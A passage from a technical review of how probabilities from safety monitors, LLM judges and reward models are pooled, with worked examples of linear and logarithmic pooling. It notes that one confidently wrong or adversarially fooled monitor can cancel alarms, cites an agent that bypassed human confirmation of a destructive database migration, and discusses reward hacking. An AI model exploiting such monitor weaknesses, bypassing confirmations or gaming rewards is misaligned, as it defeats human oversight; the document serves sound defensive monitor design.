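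Averaging logits also gives about 0.75, so it would not have solved this problem. The gain comes from counting both pieces of evidence in full, which is reasonable for two cameras that measure different things. Chen, Shi and colleagues usually left out the correction for how common each class is, and found that including it helped only slightly. That correction is much more important for a monitor of rare harms.

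### A probe combined with a safety classifier

Anthropic's safeguard for its Claude models, described in the first section, sends suspicious exchanges from a cheap probe to a stronger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how it combines the two. The final score for these exchanges is

0.55 × the probe's logit + 0.45 × the classifier's logit

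This is a logarithmic pool of two members, a probe and a separate language model that reads the text of the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set every system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, then counted the harmful answers it missed. The probe combined with a small classifier missed fewer than either did alone. It also missed fewer than a combination of two text classifiers, which was only modestly better than each classifier alone. The probe's and small classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which probably explains the larger gain.

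Cunningham and colleagues also varied the weights and found that equal weights were close to the best. They picked the best weights on the same exchanges they used to measure success, so the reported gains are probably slightly too high. They did not compare averaging logits with averaging probabilities.

That comparison would be worth making, because a threshold this strict depends on how the system ranks its most suspicious exchanges, and the two pools can rank them differently. Averaging logits favours exchanges to which one member gives an extreme probability, such as 0.9999, so the better choice depends on whether members are nearly always right when they give such probabilities. Calibration error over all traffic is a poor measure of this, because these cases are only a tiny share of the traffic.

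Other safety ensembles provide less evidence about pooling. AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, uses several language models to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, considered several combination rules and chose one mainly for its repeatability and its low rate of calling unsafe answers safe, although it had a high rate of calling safe answers unsafe. They keep the rule secret so that developers can't use it to get a perfect score.

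## LLM judges, monitors and the single-judge veto

An average of log-odds gives the most influence to the most extreme report, so one judge that assigns a grade a probability near zero can overrule several that rate it likely. This veto matters in practice because LLM judges often report extreme probabilities. Similarly, one monitor that wrongly reports "safe" with high confidence can cancel several alarms.

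### How one judge overrules five

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, derive how confident the dissenting judge has to be. Take two grades, a and b. The logarithmic pool divides both by the same constant, which cancels in their ratio:

ln(q_a/q_b) = Σ_i w_i ln(p_ia/p_ib)

Suppose five judges each give a probability of 0.6 to grade a and 0.2 to grade b, a ratio of 3 to 1. With equal weights, a sixth judge reverses their order if it favours b by more than 3⁵ = 243 to 1. The linear pool depends on differences instead of ratios:

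q_a − q_b = Σ_i w_i (p_ia − p_ib)

The five judges give grade a a total lead of 5 × 0.4 = 2. The sixth judge can take back at most 1, so it can never reverse the order. A sixth judge that favours b by 300 to 1 has these effects:

| | Grade a | Grade b | Grade c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five judges | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sixth judge | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.097 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
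| Logarithmic pool | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Each further judge that prefers grade a by 3 to 1 triples the odds a dissenting judge needs to overrule the others. With five such judges, the dissenter needs odds of more than 243 to 1. A language model exceeds that when it gives one grade 0.996 and the other 0.004, and token probabilities are often this extreme. Liu and colleagues add 0.000001 to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This limits a single judge to odds of about a million to one, which is still enough to overrule twelve judges that each prefer grade a by 3 to 1.

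The linear pool is safe here only because the five judges have a clear preference. If they each gave 0.45 to a and 0.35 to b, a's total lead would be 0.5, and a sixth judge that gave 0.1 to a and 0.7 to b would reverse the order under either pool.

A veto can be desirable when the members of a pool have goals to protect. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats a neural network as a group of sub-agents whose goals are probability distributions over outcomes. With at least three outcomes, a logarithmic pool can leave every sub-agent better off by its own measure, which a linear pool never can. The linear pool works like a lottery that picks one sub-agent to decide for all, and the winner's goals may conflict with everyone else's. A judge reports an estimate rather than a goal, so its veto is useful only when the estimate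 is right.

### One "safe" against several alarms

For monitors, the two "grades" are harmful and harmless. Suppose several equally weighted monitors report a 0.8 probability of harm, which is odds of 4, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. One more monitor cancels the alarm if its probability is low enough:

| Monitors reporting 0.8 | Cancels a logarithmic pool's alarm | Cancels a linear pool's alarm |
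|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |
| 2 | below 0.059 | impossible |
| 3 | below 0.015 | impossible |
| 5 | below 0.00098 | impossible |

A monitor can reach such a low figure through an ordinary mistake. Apollo Research observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro tended not to flag violations when a session looked like authorised work. In one case, an agent bypassed requests for human confirmation of a destructive database migration, and the model did not flag this because nothing had explicitly prohibited the bypass.

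An attacker could also try to trigger the veto deliberately. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes a small set of harmful prompts with added text that an algorithm optimized to fool a classifier. A manual check confirmed that in 20 of 22 examples the added text lowered the classifier's score from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01. These examples don't show how often such attacks succeed, but under the logarithmic pool, one score lowered to 0.01 would cancel three alarms at 0.8.

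How well the linear pool protects against a single monitor's veto depends on the alarm threshold. If one of six monitors outputs 0, the linear pool can't exceed 5/6 ≈ 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.9 any monitor can prevent the alarm by outputting 0. With a threshold of 0.05, which may suit a rare and serious harm, any monitor that outputs more than 0.3 raises the alarm, even if the other five output 0. Under the logarithmic pool with the same threshold, if the other five output 0.01, the sixth would need to output more than 0.995 to raise the alarm.

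### Floors, caps and the maximum

The simplest remedy is a floor, a minimum that replaces any lower probability before pooling. *Decision-forest voting scheme for classification of rare classes in network intrusion detection* (2021) uses one when multiplying estimates from many decision trees, because one tree's estimate of zero could otherwise rule out a label for the whole forest. According to the paper, a zero estimated from limited data doesn't show that the true probability is zero, so the floor can be lower with more training data.

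The same reasoning suggests a floor on the probabilities that monitors report. If a monitor has given 300 confident "safe" verdicts on labelled transcripts and none was wrong, its true error rate could still be about 1%. That test is too small to justify a reported probability of 0.0001.

A floor can cause a false alarm when the dissenting monitor is right. Suppose three monitors report 0.8 because an agent deleted a customer database, and a fourth reports 0.0001 because it found the message in which the user asked for the deletion. Without a floor, the logarithmic pool is 0.22 and no reviewer sees the transcript. With a floor of 0.02, the pool is 0.52, which raises a false alarm. A floor of 0.01 would avoid this false alarm but would also let the fourth monitor override the other three when it is wrong.

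A cap, conversely, limits how far one confident "harmful" rating can raise the pool. If three monitors report 0.2 and a fourth reports 0.99, the logarithmic pool is 0.53. A cap of 0.98 lowers it to 0.48. An operator who fears missed harms more than wasted reviews can use a floor without a cap, but this shifts the pool upwards, so the operator may need to adjust the alarm threshold.

With the median, no single monitor can veto in either direction. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) describes the median as a more robust alternative to the mean for combining text classifiers, and warns that multiplying scores lets one low score nearly eliminate a class. In the database example, the median is 0.8 whatever the fourth monitor reports. But this also means that the fourth monitor's score would have no effect if it were the only one to detect a real harm.

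Taking the maximum lets any monitor raise an alarm that the others can't cancel, but it also produces more false alarms. If monitor i wrongly flags a share φ_i of harmless transcripts and the monitors' mistakes are independent, the combined share is 1 − Π_i (1 − φ_i). Whether or not the mistakes are independent, the combined share lies between the largest φ_i and the sum of all the φ_i. Six monitors that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless transcripts would together flag 11.4% if their mistakes were independent. Among 10,000 transcripts of which 1.8% are harmful, that means about 1,120 false alarms, compared with 196 for one monitor. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 2%, the operator would have to tighten each monitor's threshold until it wrongly flagged only a third of a percent, and the monitors would then miss more harms.

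Gosmar and Dahl (2025) measured this trade-off in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, using 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages between AI agents, all synthetic. The language model Gemma 4 12B wrongly flagged 57 of the harmless messages. Letting a set of fixed rules and a behavioural check each flag messages on their own as well added 27 false alarms and didn't improve the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Requiring all the components or a majority of them to agree lost most of the detections, because the weaker components could then block the model's alarms. A cascade performed as well as the model alone; in it, only the most precise rules could raise an alarm without the model.

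*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models' answers, uses a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Its argument is that the mean dilutes a rare but severe harm that only one judge noticed, while the maximum depends too much on a single judge. The compromise, called log-sum-exp, can be written as

τ ln[(e^(x_1/τ) + … + e^(x_m/τ))/m]

where the x_i are the judges' harm scores. A large τ gives nearly the mean and a small τ nearly the maximum. For monitors A, B and C, with reports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02, the result is 0.57 for τ = 1, 0.68 for τ = 0.3 and 0.80 for τ = 0.1. These are scores and not probabilities: with τ = 0.1, the same formula gives "harmless" 0.87.

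### Six judges and ten test conditions

Liu and colleagues' system, JudgeMoE, pools grades from six open language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge's token probabilities give a probability for every grade. A small neural network, trained on outputs that people had graded, uses these distributions to set the judges' weights separately for each output. The system then pools the distributions logarithmically and returns the expected grade.

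They tested it in ten conditions: summaries, dialogue, explanations, helpfulness and translations, each graded from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. They measured the Spearman correlation with human scores, which is 1 if the two sets of scores put the outputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

A direct comparison of linear and logarithmic pooling involved training two kinds of weighting network with each. One was an ordinary feed-forward network. The other, DeepSets, applies the same small network to each judge, so the order of the judges doesn't matter.

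| Weighting network | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.3623 | 0.3751 |
| DeepSets | 0.3831 | 0.4068 |

The logarithmic pool did better with both networks. Each average varied by less than 0.003 across three training runs with different random seeds, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gaps. The choice of network mattered somewhat more than the choice of pool, since DeepSets with a linear pool beat the feed-forward network with a logarithmic one.

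The result applies to learned weights. A network that can lower a judge's weight to almost zero when its report looks unreliable can remove much of the danger of the veto, which may be why the logarithmic pool did well here. With equal weights it did much worse. In the main experiment, which used a different training schedule, the averages were:

| Method | Mean correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
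| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.304 |
| Logarithmic pool, fixed weights based on the judges' errors | 0.341 |
| Best single judge in each condition | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

Only the gain over equal weights was statistically clear. The best single judge is a demanding baseline because it varied by condition, and nobody could have known in advance which judge to choose. Liu and colleagues then added six conditions without changing the design. Across all sixteen, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039, a statistically significant difference, and scored higher in twelve. Its average lead of 0.025 over the fixed weights was not statistically significant.

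JudgeMoE's pool is also slightly extremized. It divides the averaged log-probabilities by a temperature of 0.7, so the weights effectively sum to 1.43. A temperature of 1 gave almost the same correlation (0.3828 compared with 0.3832). The temperature doesn't change the veto threshold of 243 to 1, because it scales every judge's influence equally.

A single larger judge may perform better than a pool of small ones and use less computation. When Liu and colleagues compared them on four conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone had an average correlation of 0.571 and JudgeMoE had 0.497. By their estimate, running JudgeMoE's six small judges takes 1.43 times as much computation as running DeepSeek-V3.2.

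### The translation test

JudgeMoE's worst failure was on about 150,000 graded translations, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool of all six judges, equal weights | 0.0016 |
| JudgeMoE with all six judges | 0.0376 |
| Logarithmic pool without Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0389 |
| Best single judge, Gemma-2-9B | 0.1413 |
| Logarithmic pool of two selected judges | 0.1473 |
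| JudgeMoE retrained on the two selected judges | 0.1648 |

Liu and colleagues blame the veto of a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Its grades had a correlation of −0.148 with the human grades and differed from them by 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge with errors this large could well veto the right grade.

But the veto explains only part of the failure. Removing Qwen2.5-7B raised the equal-weight pool only to 0.0389. JudgeMoE's network had already reduced that judge's average weight to 0.006, and at that weight even a million-to-one preference changes the ratio between two grades by only about 9%. Yet JudgeMoE reached only 0.0376. The four judges other than Gemma-2-9B had correlations between −0.03 and 0.09, so the pool combined one useful judge with several that contributed almost nothing. A linear pool might have failed too, but Liu and colleagues don't report an equal-weight one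 for this test.

The coarse scale contributed to the problem. With grades from 1 to 10, the equal-weight pool of all six judges reached 0.1504, the best single judge 0.1797, and JudgeMoE 0.2293.

Choosing judges using labelled data was the more effective fix. Liu and colleagues ranked 120 candidates, both single judges and pools of selected judges, on a validation set, and the ranking on the test set was nearly the same.

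Adding a good judge didn't always help. COMET, a specialized measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.433 on the scale from 1 to 10. Adding it to three language models raised the correlation of their equal-weight logarithmic pool from 0.203 to 0.393, but lowered that of JudgeMoE, which learns its weights, from 0.247 to 0.162. The learned weights caused the drop, since the equal-weight pool had the same members and improved.

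### Averaging severity grades

Apollo Research's comparison of 16 models on 2,904 coding-agent transcripts, described in the first section, combined severity grades by plain averaging. This is linear pooling in another form. If judge i gives probability p_ik to grade k, the average of the judges' expected grades is

Σ_i w_i (Σ_k k p_ik) = Σ_k k (Σ_i w_i p_ik)

The right-hand side is the expected grade of the linear pool, so averaging expected grades gives the same number as pooling the full distributions linearly and then taking the expectation.

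Averaging the judges' expected grades does not generally give the expected grade of the logarithmic pool. Suppose one judge gives probability 0.5 each to severity 2 and severity 8, and another gives 0.999 to severity 2 and 0.001 to severity 8. Their expected grades are 5.0 and 2.0, which average to 3.5, the same as the linear pool's expected grade. The logarithmic pool gives severity 8 a probability of 0.03, so its expected grade is 2.2.

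Apollo didn't test logarithmic pooling, and its data would have made that difficult. Each monitor gave a single grade with a written rationale. If one monitor's 5 and another's 7 are treated as certain, every grade has zero probability under at least one monitor, so the logarithmic pool is undefined. A team would need token probabilities, which Claude models don't return, or enough repeated runs to estimate each model's distribution.

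Averaging models from different providers beat averaging repeated runs of one model, but the gain over the best single monitor was small. Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference grades. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The lowest average error fell from 0.90 grades for one model to 0.85 for two and 0.82 for three. Apollo picked these combinations using the same transcripts it scored them on. With 560 possible trios, some would look good by chance, so the true gains are probably smaller. The trio of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.89 per transcript, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone, but two cheap models together often beat a single run of an expensive one.

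Errors were most similar between models from the same provider. The correlation reached 0.78 between two Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If two equally accurate monitors have errors with a correlation of 0.78, averaging them removes only 11% of the error variance. Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's transcript rankings were closer to each other (0.93) than any model's rankings were to the reference.

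These correlations may be too high, because any mistake in a reference grade appears as an error shared by every monitor. Only 45 transcripts had the highest severity, so the study provides little evidence about the cases where a cancelled alarm would do the most damage.

Plain averaging can still cancel alarms. If two monitors grade a transcript 10 and a third grades it 1, the average is 7, which is below an alarm threshold of 8. In the first section's example of an agent that ran a full production pipeline, the grades of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 average 6, which is below a threshold of 7, although GPT-5.5's grade alone would have reached it.

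### How many independent votes a panel contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of m judges with an average correlation of ρ has m/(1 + (m−1)ρ) effective votes, the same expression that gave the total weight for overlapping evidence. This panel has 2.2 effective votes.

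The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The product rule would be far too confident here because it treats nine agreeing judges as nine independent pieces of evidence.

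*SynthAVE* (2026) made a similar measurement with 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data for online shops. Liu and colleagues also report an average correlation, from which the formula gives the last number in this table:

| | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 0.78 | 1.2 |

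The correlations aren't directly comparable. Kohli counted each answer as right or wrong, while Liu and colleagues used the size of the error in a grade. Those errors also include noise in the human scores, which is the same for all the judges.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE*'s panel beat each of its members, although it had only slightly more effective votes than Kohli's.

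The two studies differ on whether using judges from different families is much safer. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore a weak substitute for measuring their correlation on labelled cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.46.

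Unequal or negative weights can sometimes cancel a shared bias, so the formula, which describes an equal-weight average, does not establish Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can overcome the shared errors. The experiments show only that the methods Kohli tried had limited success. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method that used the correlations themselves closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than simple voting on another. All of these methods combined votes, so the experiments do not show how linear and logarithmic pools of the same judges' probabilities would compare.

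Agreement among judges can also come from a shared preference that people don't have. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between a model and a person. On whether an answer met verifiable requirements, the model–human correlation was 0.418, much closer to the 0.474 between people. Averaging more models moved the result towards the models' common view rather than the human one. Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling can correct such a bias, because both return the judges' shared distribution when they all agree.

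### A reliability parameter for each judge

Plain averaging gives a careful judge and an erratic one the same weight. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell them apart without human labels. Its judges compare two outputs at a time and give a probability that the first is better. The paper fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a score and predicts each comparison from the difference between the two outputs' scores.

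If all judges compare the same pairs, fitting this model to all their probabilities at once gives the same scores as fitting it to the average probability for each pair. The standard method is therefore a linear pool with equal weights. Qian and colleagues' version, BT-σ, gives each judge k a number σ_k and divides the score differences by it to predict that judge's probabilities. If one output's score is 2 higher than another's, the model predicts a probability of 0.88 from a judge with σ = 1 and 0.62 from a judge with σ = 4. The equations for the scores weight judge k's deviations from the prediction by 1/σ_k, so a judge with a large σ has less influence.

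The method finds the scores and the σ values together, by making the judges' observed comparisons as probable as possible. A judge gets a large σ if its probabilities are close to 0.5 or contradict each other, for example if it prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Qian and colleagues tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The correlations with human rankings were:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
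|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry on averaged probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| The same, after calibrating each judge with human labels | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-σ, no human labels | 0.505 | 0.598 |

BT-σ did slightly better than calibration with human labels. On the summaries, though, Gemma-2-9B alone, with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, did almost as well as the whole panel, scoring 0.504. Plain averaging with the seven weaker judges lowered the score to 0.494, and the reliability parameters did little more than recover that loss. These parameters would be most useful to a team that has no labels and so can't tell which judge is best.

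The parameters mostly measure consistency. On the summaries, 1/σ_k correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself and at 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. A judge that is always wrong in the same way can therefore get a large weight. Qian and colleagues give the example of a majority of judges that consistently prefer longer answers. BT-σ would treat those judges as reliable and favour long answers in the final ranking.

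## Reward models: averaging scores or averaging win probabilities

A team with several reward models can average the scores they give each output, which is logarithmic pooling. It can instead convert each model's scores into the probability that one output beats another and average those probabilities, which is linear pooling.

### From scores to win probabilities

Most reward models learn from pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that output a beats output b equal the difference of their scores:

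ln[P(a beats b)/P(b beats a)] = r(a) − r(b)

A gap of 0 gives a a win probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.881 and a gap of 4 gives 0.982. If reward model i has weight w_i, the gap between the averaged scores is

Σ_i w_i r_i(a) − Σ_i w_i r_i(b) = Σ_i w_i [r_i(a) − r_i(b)]

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the models' log-odds, so averaging scores gives the logarithmic pool of their win probabilities. If two equally weighted models have gaps of 4 and 0, the average gap is 2 and the pooled win probability is 0.881. Averaging their win probabilities, 0.982 and 0.5, instead gives 0.741.

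*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) extends this to a choice among any number of outputs, where an output's chance of being picked as best is proportional to exp(score). The paper also pairs each of the other generalized means with a way of combining scores, and it pairs the linear pool with the logarithm of the average of exp(r_i). The paper assumes that all the scores share a lower bound, but this wider claim needs a stronger condition. If one model scores two outputs 4 and 0 and another scores both 0, the linear pool gives the first output a win probability of 0.741, while the paired formula gives 0.965. The two agree if the team first shifts each model's scores so that the values of exp(r) have the same total for every model, a step the logarithmic pool doesn't need.

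Because averaging scores is externally Bayesian, a team that wants to penalize long answers can subtract the penalty from each model's scores or from their average and get the same result.

### What training on an average reward produces

Developers often train a language model to earn high rewards while penalizing it for moving far from the model they started with. If π_0(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the trained model's, this KL-regularized training maximizes

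E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_0)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a distribution π* with π*(y) proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β). This follows because the objective equals −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant, which is highest when π = π*.

Now let π_i be the model that reward r_i alone would produce. If the weights sum to one,

π_0 exp(Σ_i w_i r_i/β) = Π_i [π_0 exp(r_i/β)]^(w_i)

and each factor on the right is proportional to π_i^(w_i). Training on the average reward therefore produces the normalized geometric mean of the separately trained models, which is their logarithmic pool. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equal probability and β is 1:

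| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second reward | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Model trained on the first reward | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Model trained on the second reward | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Model trained on the average reward | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| One of the two models, picked at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The linear pool, in the last row, gives the compromise answer no more probability than either model does, whereas averaging the rewards makes that answer the most likely.

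*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to let users change the reward weights at any time without retraining. It trains one model per reward and, at each step, takes the weighted geometric mean of the models' next-token probabilities. This is an approximation, because the exact pool requires normalizing over all possible answers. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, this method earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. Training directly on the combined reward balanced harmlessness against humour better, but it requires a new training run for every set of weights.

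### The scores must share a scale

Multiplying one reward model's scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant, as with classifiers' logits. Suppose one model scores a higher than b by 1, and another scores b higher than a by 0.8. With equal weights, a leads by 0.1 on average. If the second model's scores were three times as large, b would lead by 0.7.

The Bradley–Terry model gives scores a natural unit, since a gap of 2 between two outputs should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. A developer can check this on labelled pairs and rescale any model that is overconfident. Ratings from 1 to 10 have no such unit, so a developer must convert them before adding them to Bradley–Terry scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use separate data to convert every model's scores to a common scale,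 and warn that replacing scores with ranks isn't enough to make them comparable.

### Averaged win probabilities that fit no single scale

Averaging win probabilities creates a different problem. Suppose two reward models score outputs a, b and c. The first scores a 4 points higher than b and gives b and c the same score, while the second gives a and b the same score and scores b 4 points higher than c.

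| | a beats b | b beats c | a beats c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Averaged scores | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Averaged win probabilities | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| Single scale that fits the first two averages | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.891 |

A win probability of 0.741 corresponds to a score gap of 1.05. On a single scale, *a* must then lead *c* by two such gaps, or 2.10, which gives a win probability of 0.891. But the averaged probability is 0.982, which corresponds to log-odds of 4. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures such departures from the Bradley–Terry model in log-odds, and here the departure is 4 − 2.10 = 1.90.

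*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test for whether a set of win probabilities fits some reward scale exactly. The probabilities fit if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a", the log-odds sum to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 with averaged scores and 1.05 + 1.05 − 4 = −1.90 with averaged probabilities.

Each averaged probability is valid on its own. All three lie between 0 and 1, unlike some of the fitted sums described earlier, and they rank a above b above c, as the averaged scores do. If half of the users have the first model's preferences and half have the second's, then 0.741, 0.741 and 0.982 are the right forecasts of how a random user would choose. They don't fit a single Bradley–Terry model because a mixture of two different Bradley–Terry populations generally isn't a Bradley–Terry population.

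Averaging win probabilities causes a problem when a team needs one reward per output, for instance to train a model. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the three averages, with equal weight on each comparison, gives reward gaps of about 1.32 between adjacent outputs and win probabilities of 0.79, 0.79 and 0.93. None of these probabilities matches the average it was fitted to.

With three reward models, averaged win probabilities can form a cycle. Suppose the models score a, b and c as (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4). The average probability is 0.593 that a beats b, that b beats c and that c beats a, so no output is best. Averaging the scores gives each output 2, a three-way tie. This is a version of the Condorcet paradox, in which each voter has a consistent ranking but majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*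 (2025) shows that, when there are no ties, a reward model can reproduce the direction of every group preference if and only if there is no such cycle.

Real preferences can also be cyclic. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A failed cycle test may therefore reflect real differences between people, which averaging scores would hide. Passing the test doesn't prove quality either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habit of preferring concise answers or familiar formats fits a reward scale perfectly.

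### How training exploits an average

Reward models make mistakes, and training a model against them searches for outputs that score highly, including those that do so by mistake. Researchers call the result reward hacking, or overoptimization when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

An average score is exposed to this because scores have no upper limit. Suppose five reward models score three answers as follows, and the last two columns apply two more cautious rules:

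| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fools one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean prefers the second answer to the first because one model's error outweighs the judgement of the other four. Averaging win probabilities limits the effect of that error because no model's win probability can exceed 1. Against a reference output with a score of 0, the first answer, which is sound, has an average win probability of 0.73, and the second, which fools one model, has 0.60. But no rule that uses only these scores can detect the problem with the third answer.

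### The minimum and the variance penalty

The minimum rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble:

R_min(y) = min_i r_i(y)

The variance-penalized mean subtracts a multiple λ of the variance of the members' scores:

R_var(y) = r̄(y) − λ · (1/m) Σ_i [r_i(y) − r̄(y)]²

where r̄(y) is the mean of the m scores. Both rules lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it.

The minimum of several reward models' scores depends on each model's zero point. If one model scores answers a and b as 1 and 0, and another scores them as 0.5 and 2, the minimum favours a, with 0.5 against 0. If the first model's scores were all 5 higher, its preferences would be unchanged, but the minimum would favour b, with 2 against 0.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the zero point for any prompt, which makes both the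 minimum and the median meaningless. They fix this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The variance penalty doesn't depend on the scores' zero point but does depend on their unit, because doubling all scores doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. It can also reduce an answer's reward when one model's score rises. With four scores of 0, a fifth score of x and λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.2x − 0.08x², which falls as x rises above 1.25. That is useful if the fifth model is wrong, but if it is the only model that scores a good answer correctly, the penalty lowers that answer's reward.

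The minimum also gives every member a veto, which a member can use to promote one answer by lowering the other's score. In an example from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, one person gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. Taking the minimum for each answer and normalizing gives the first answer 1/3. If the one person instead reports 0.87, the minimum for the first answer stays at 0.2, but the minimum for the second drops from 0.4 to 0.13. The first answer's pooled probability then rises to about 0.6, the value that person wanted.

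A team can apply the minimum to trained models instead of rewards. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate parts of the preference data. They give each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, after adjusting for each model's zero. For the two models in the training example above, this would give the compromise answer a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for the geometric mean. To sample from the result, they draw an answer from one model and accept it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability. About half of the draws would be accepted in the example, and fewer would be if the models disagreed more. Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of prompts and answers,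 the method can compete with any policy whose answers the data covers well, even if the data covers other answers badly. It also did better than ordinary direct preference optimization on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Early experiments with reward ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of these rules on language models, though it was small by today's standards. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. On these labels they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the ensemble, either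 by picking the best of up to 12,500 answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large reward model.

In the main best-of-n test, which used reward models with 44 million parameters, all three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell as n grew when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

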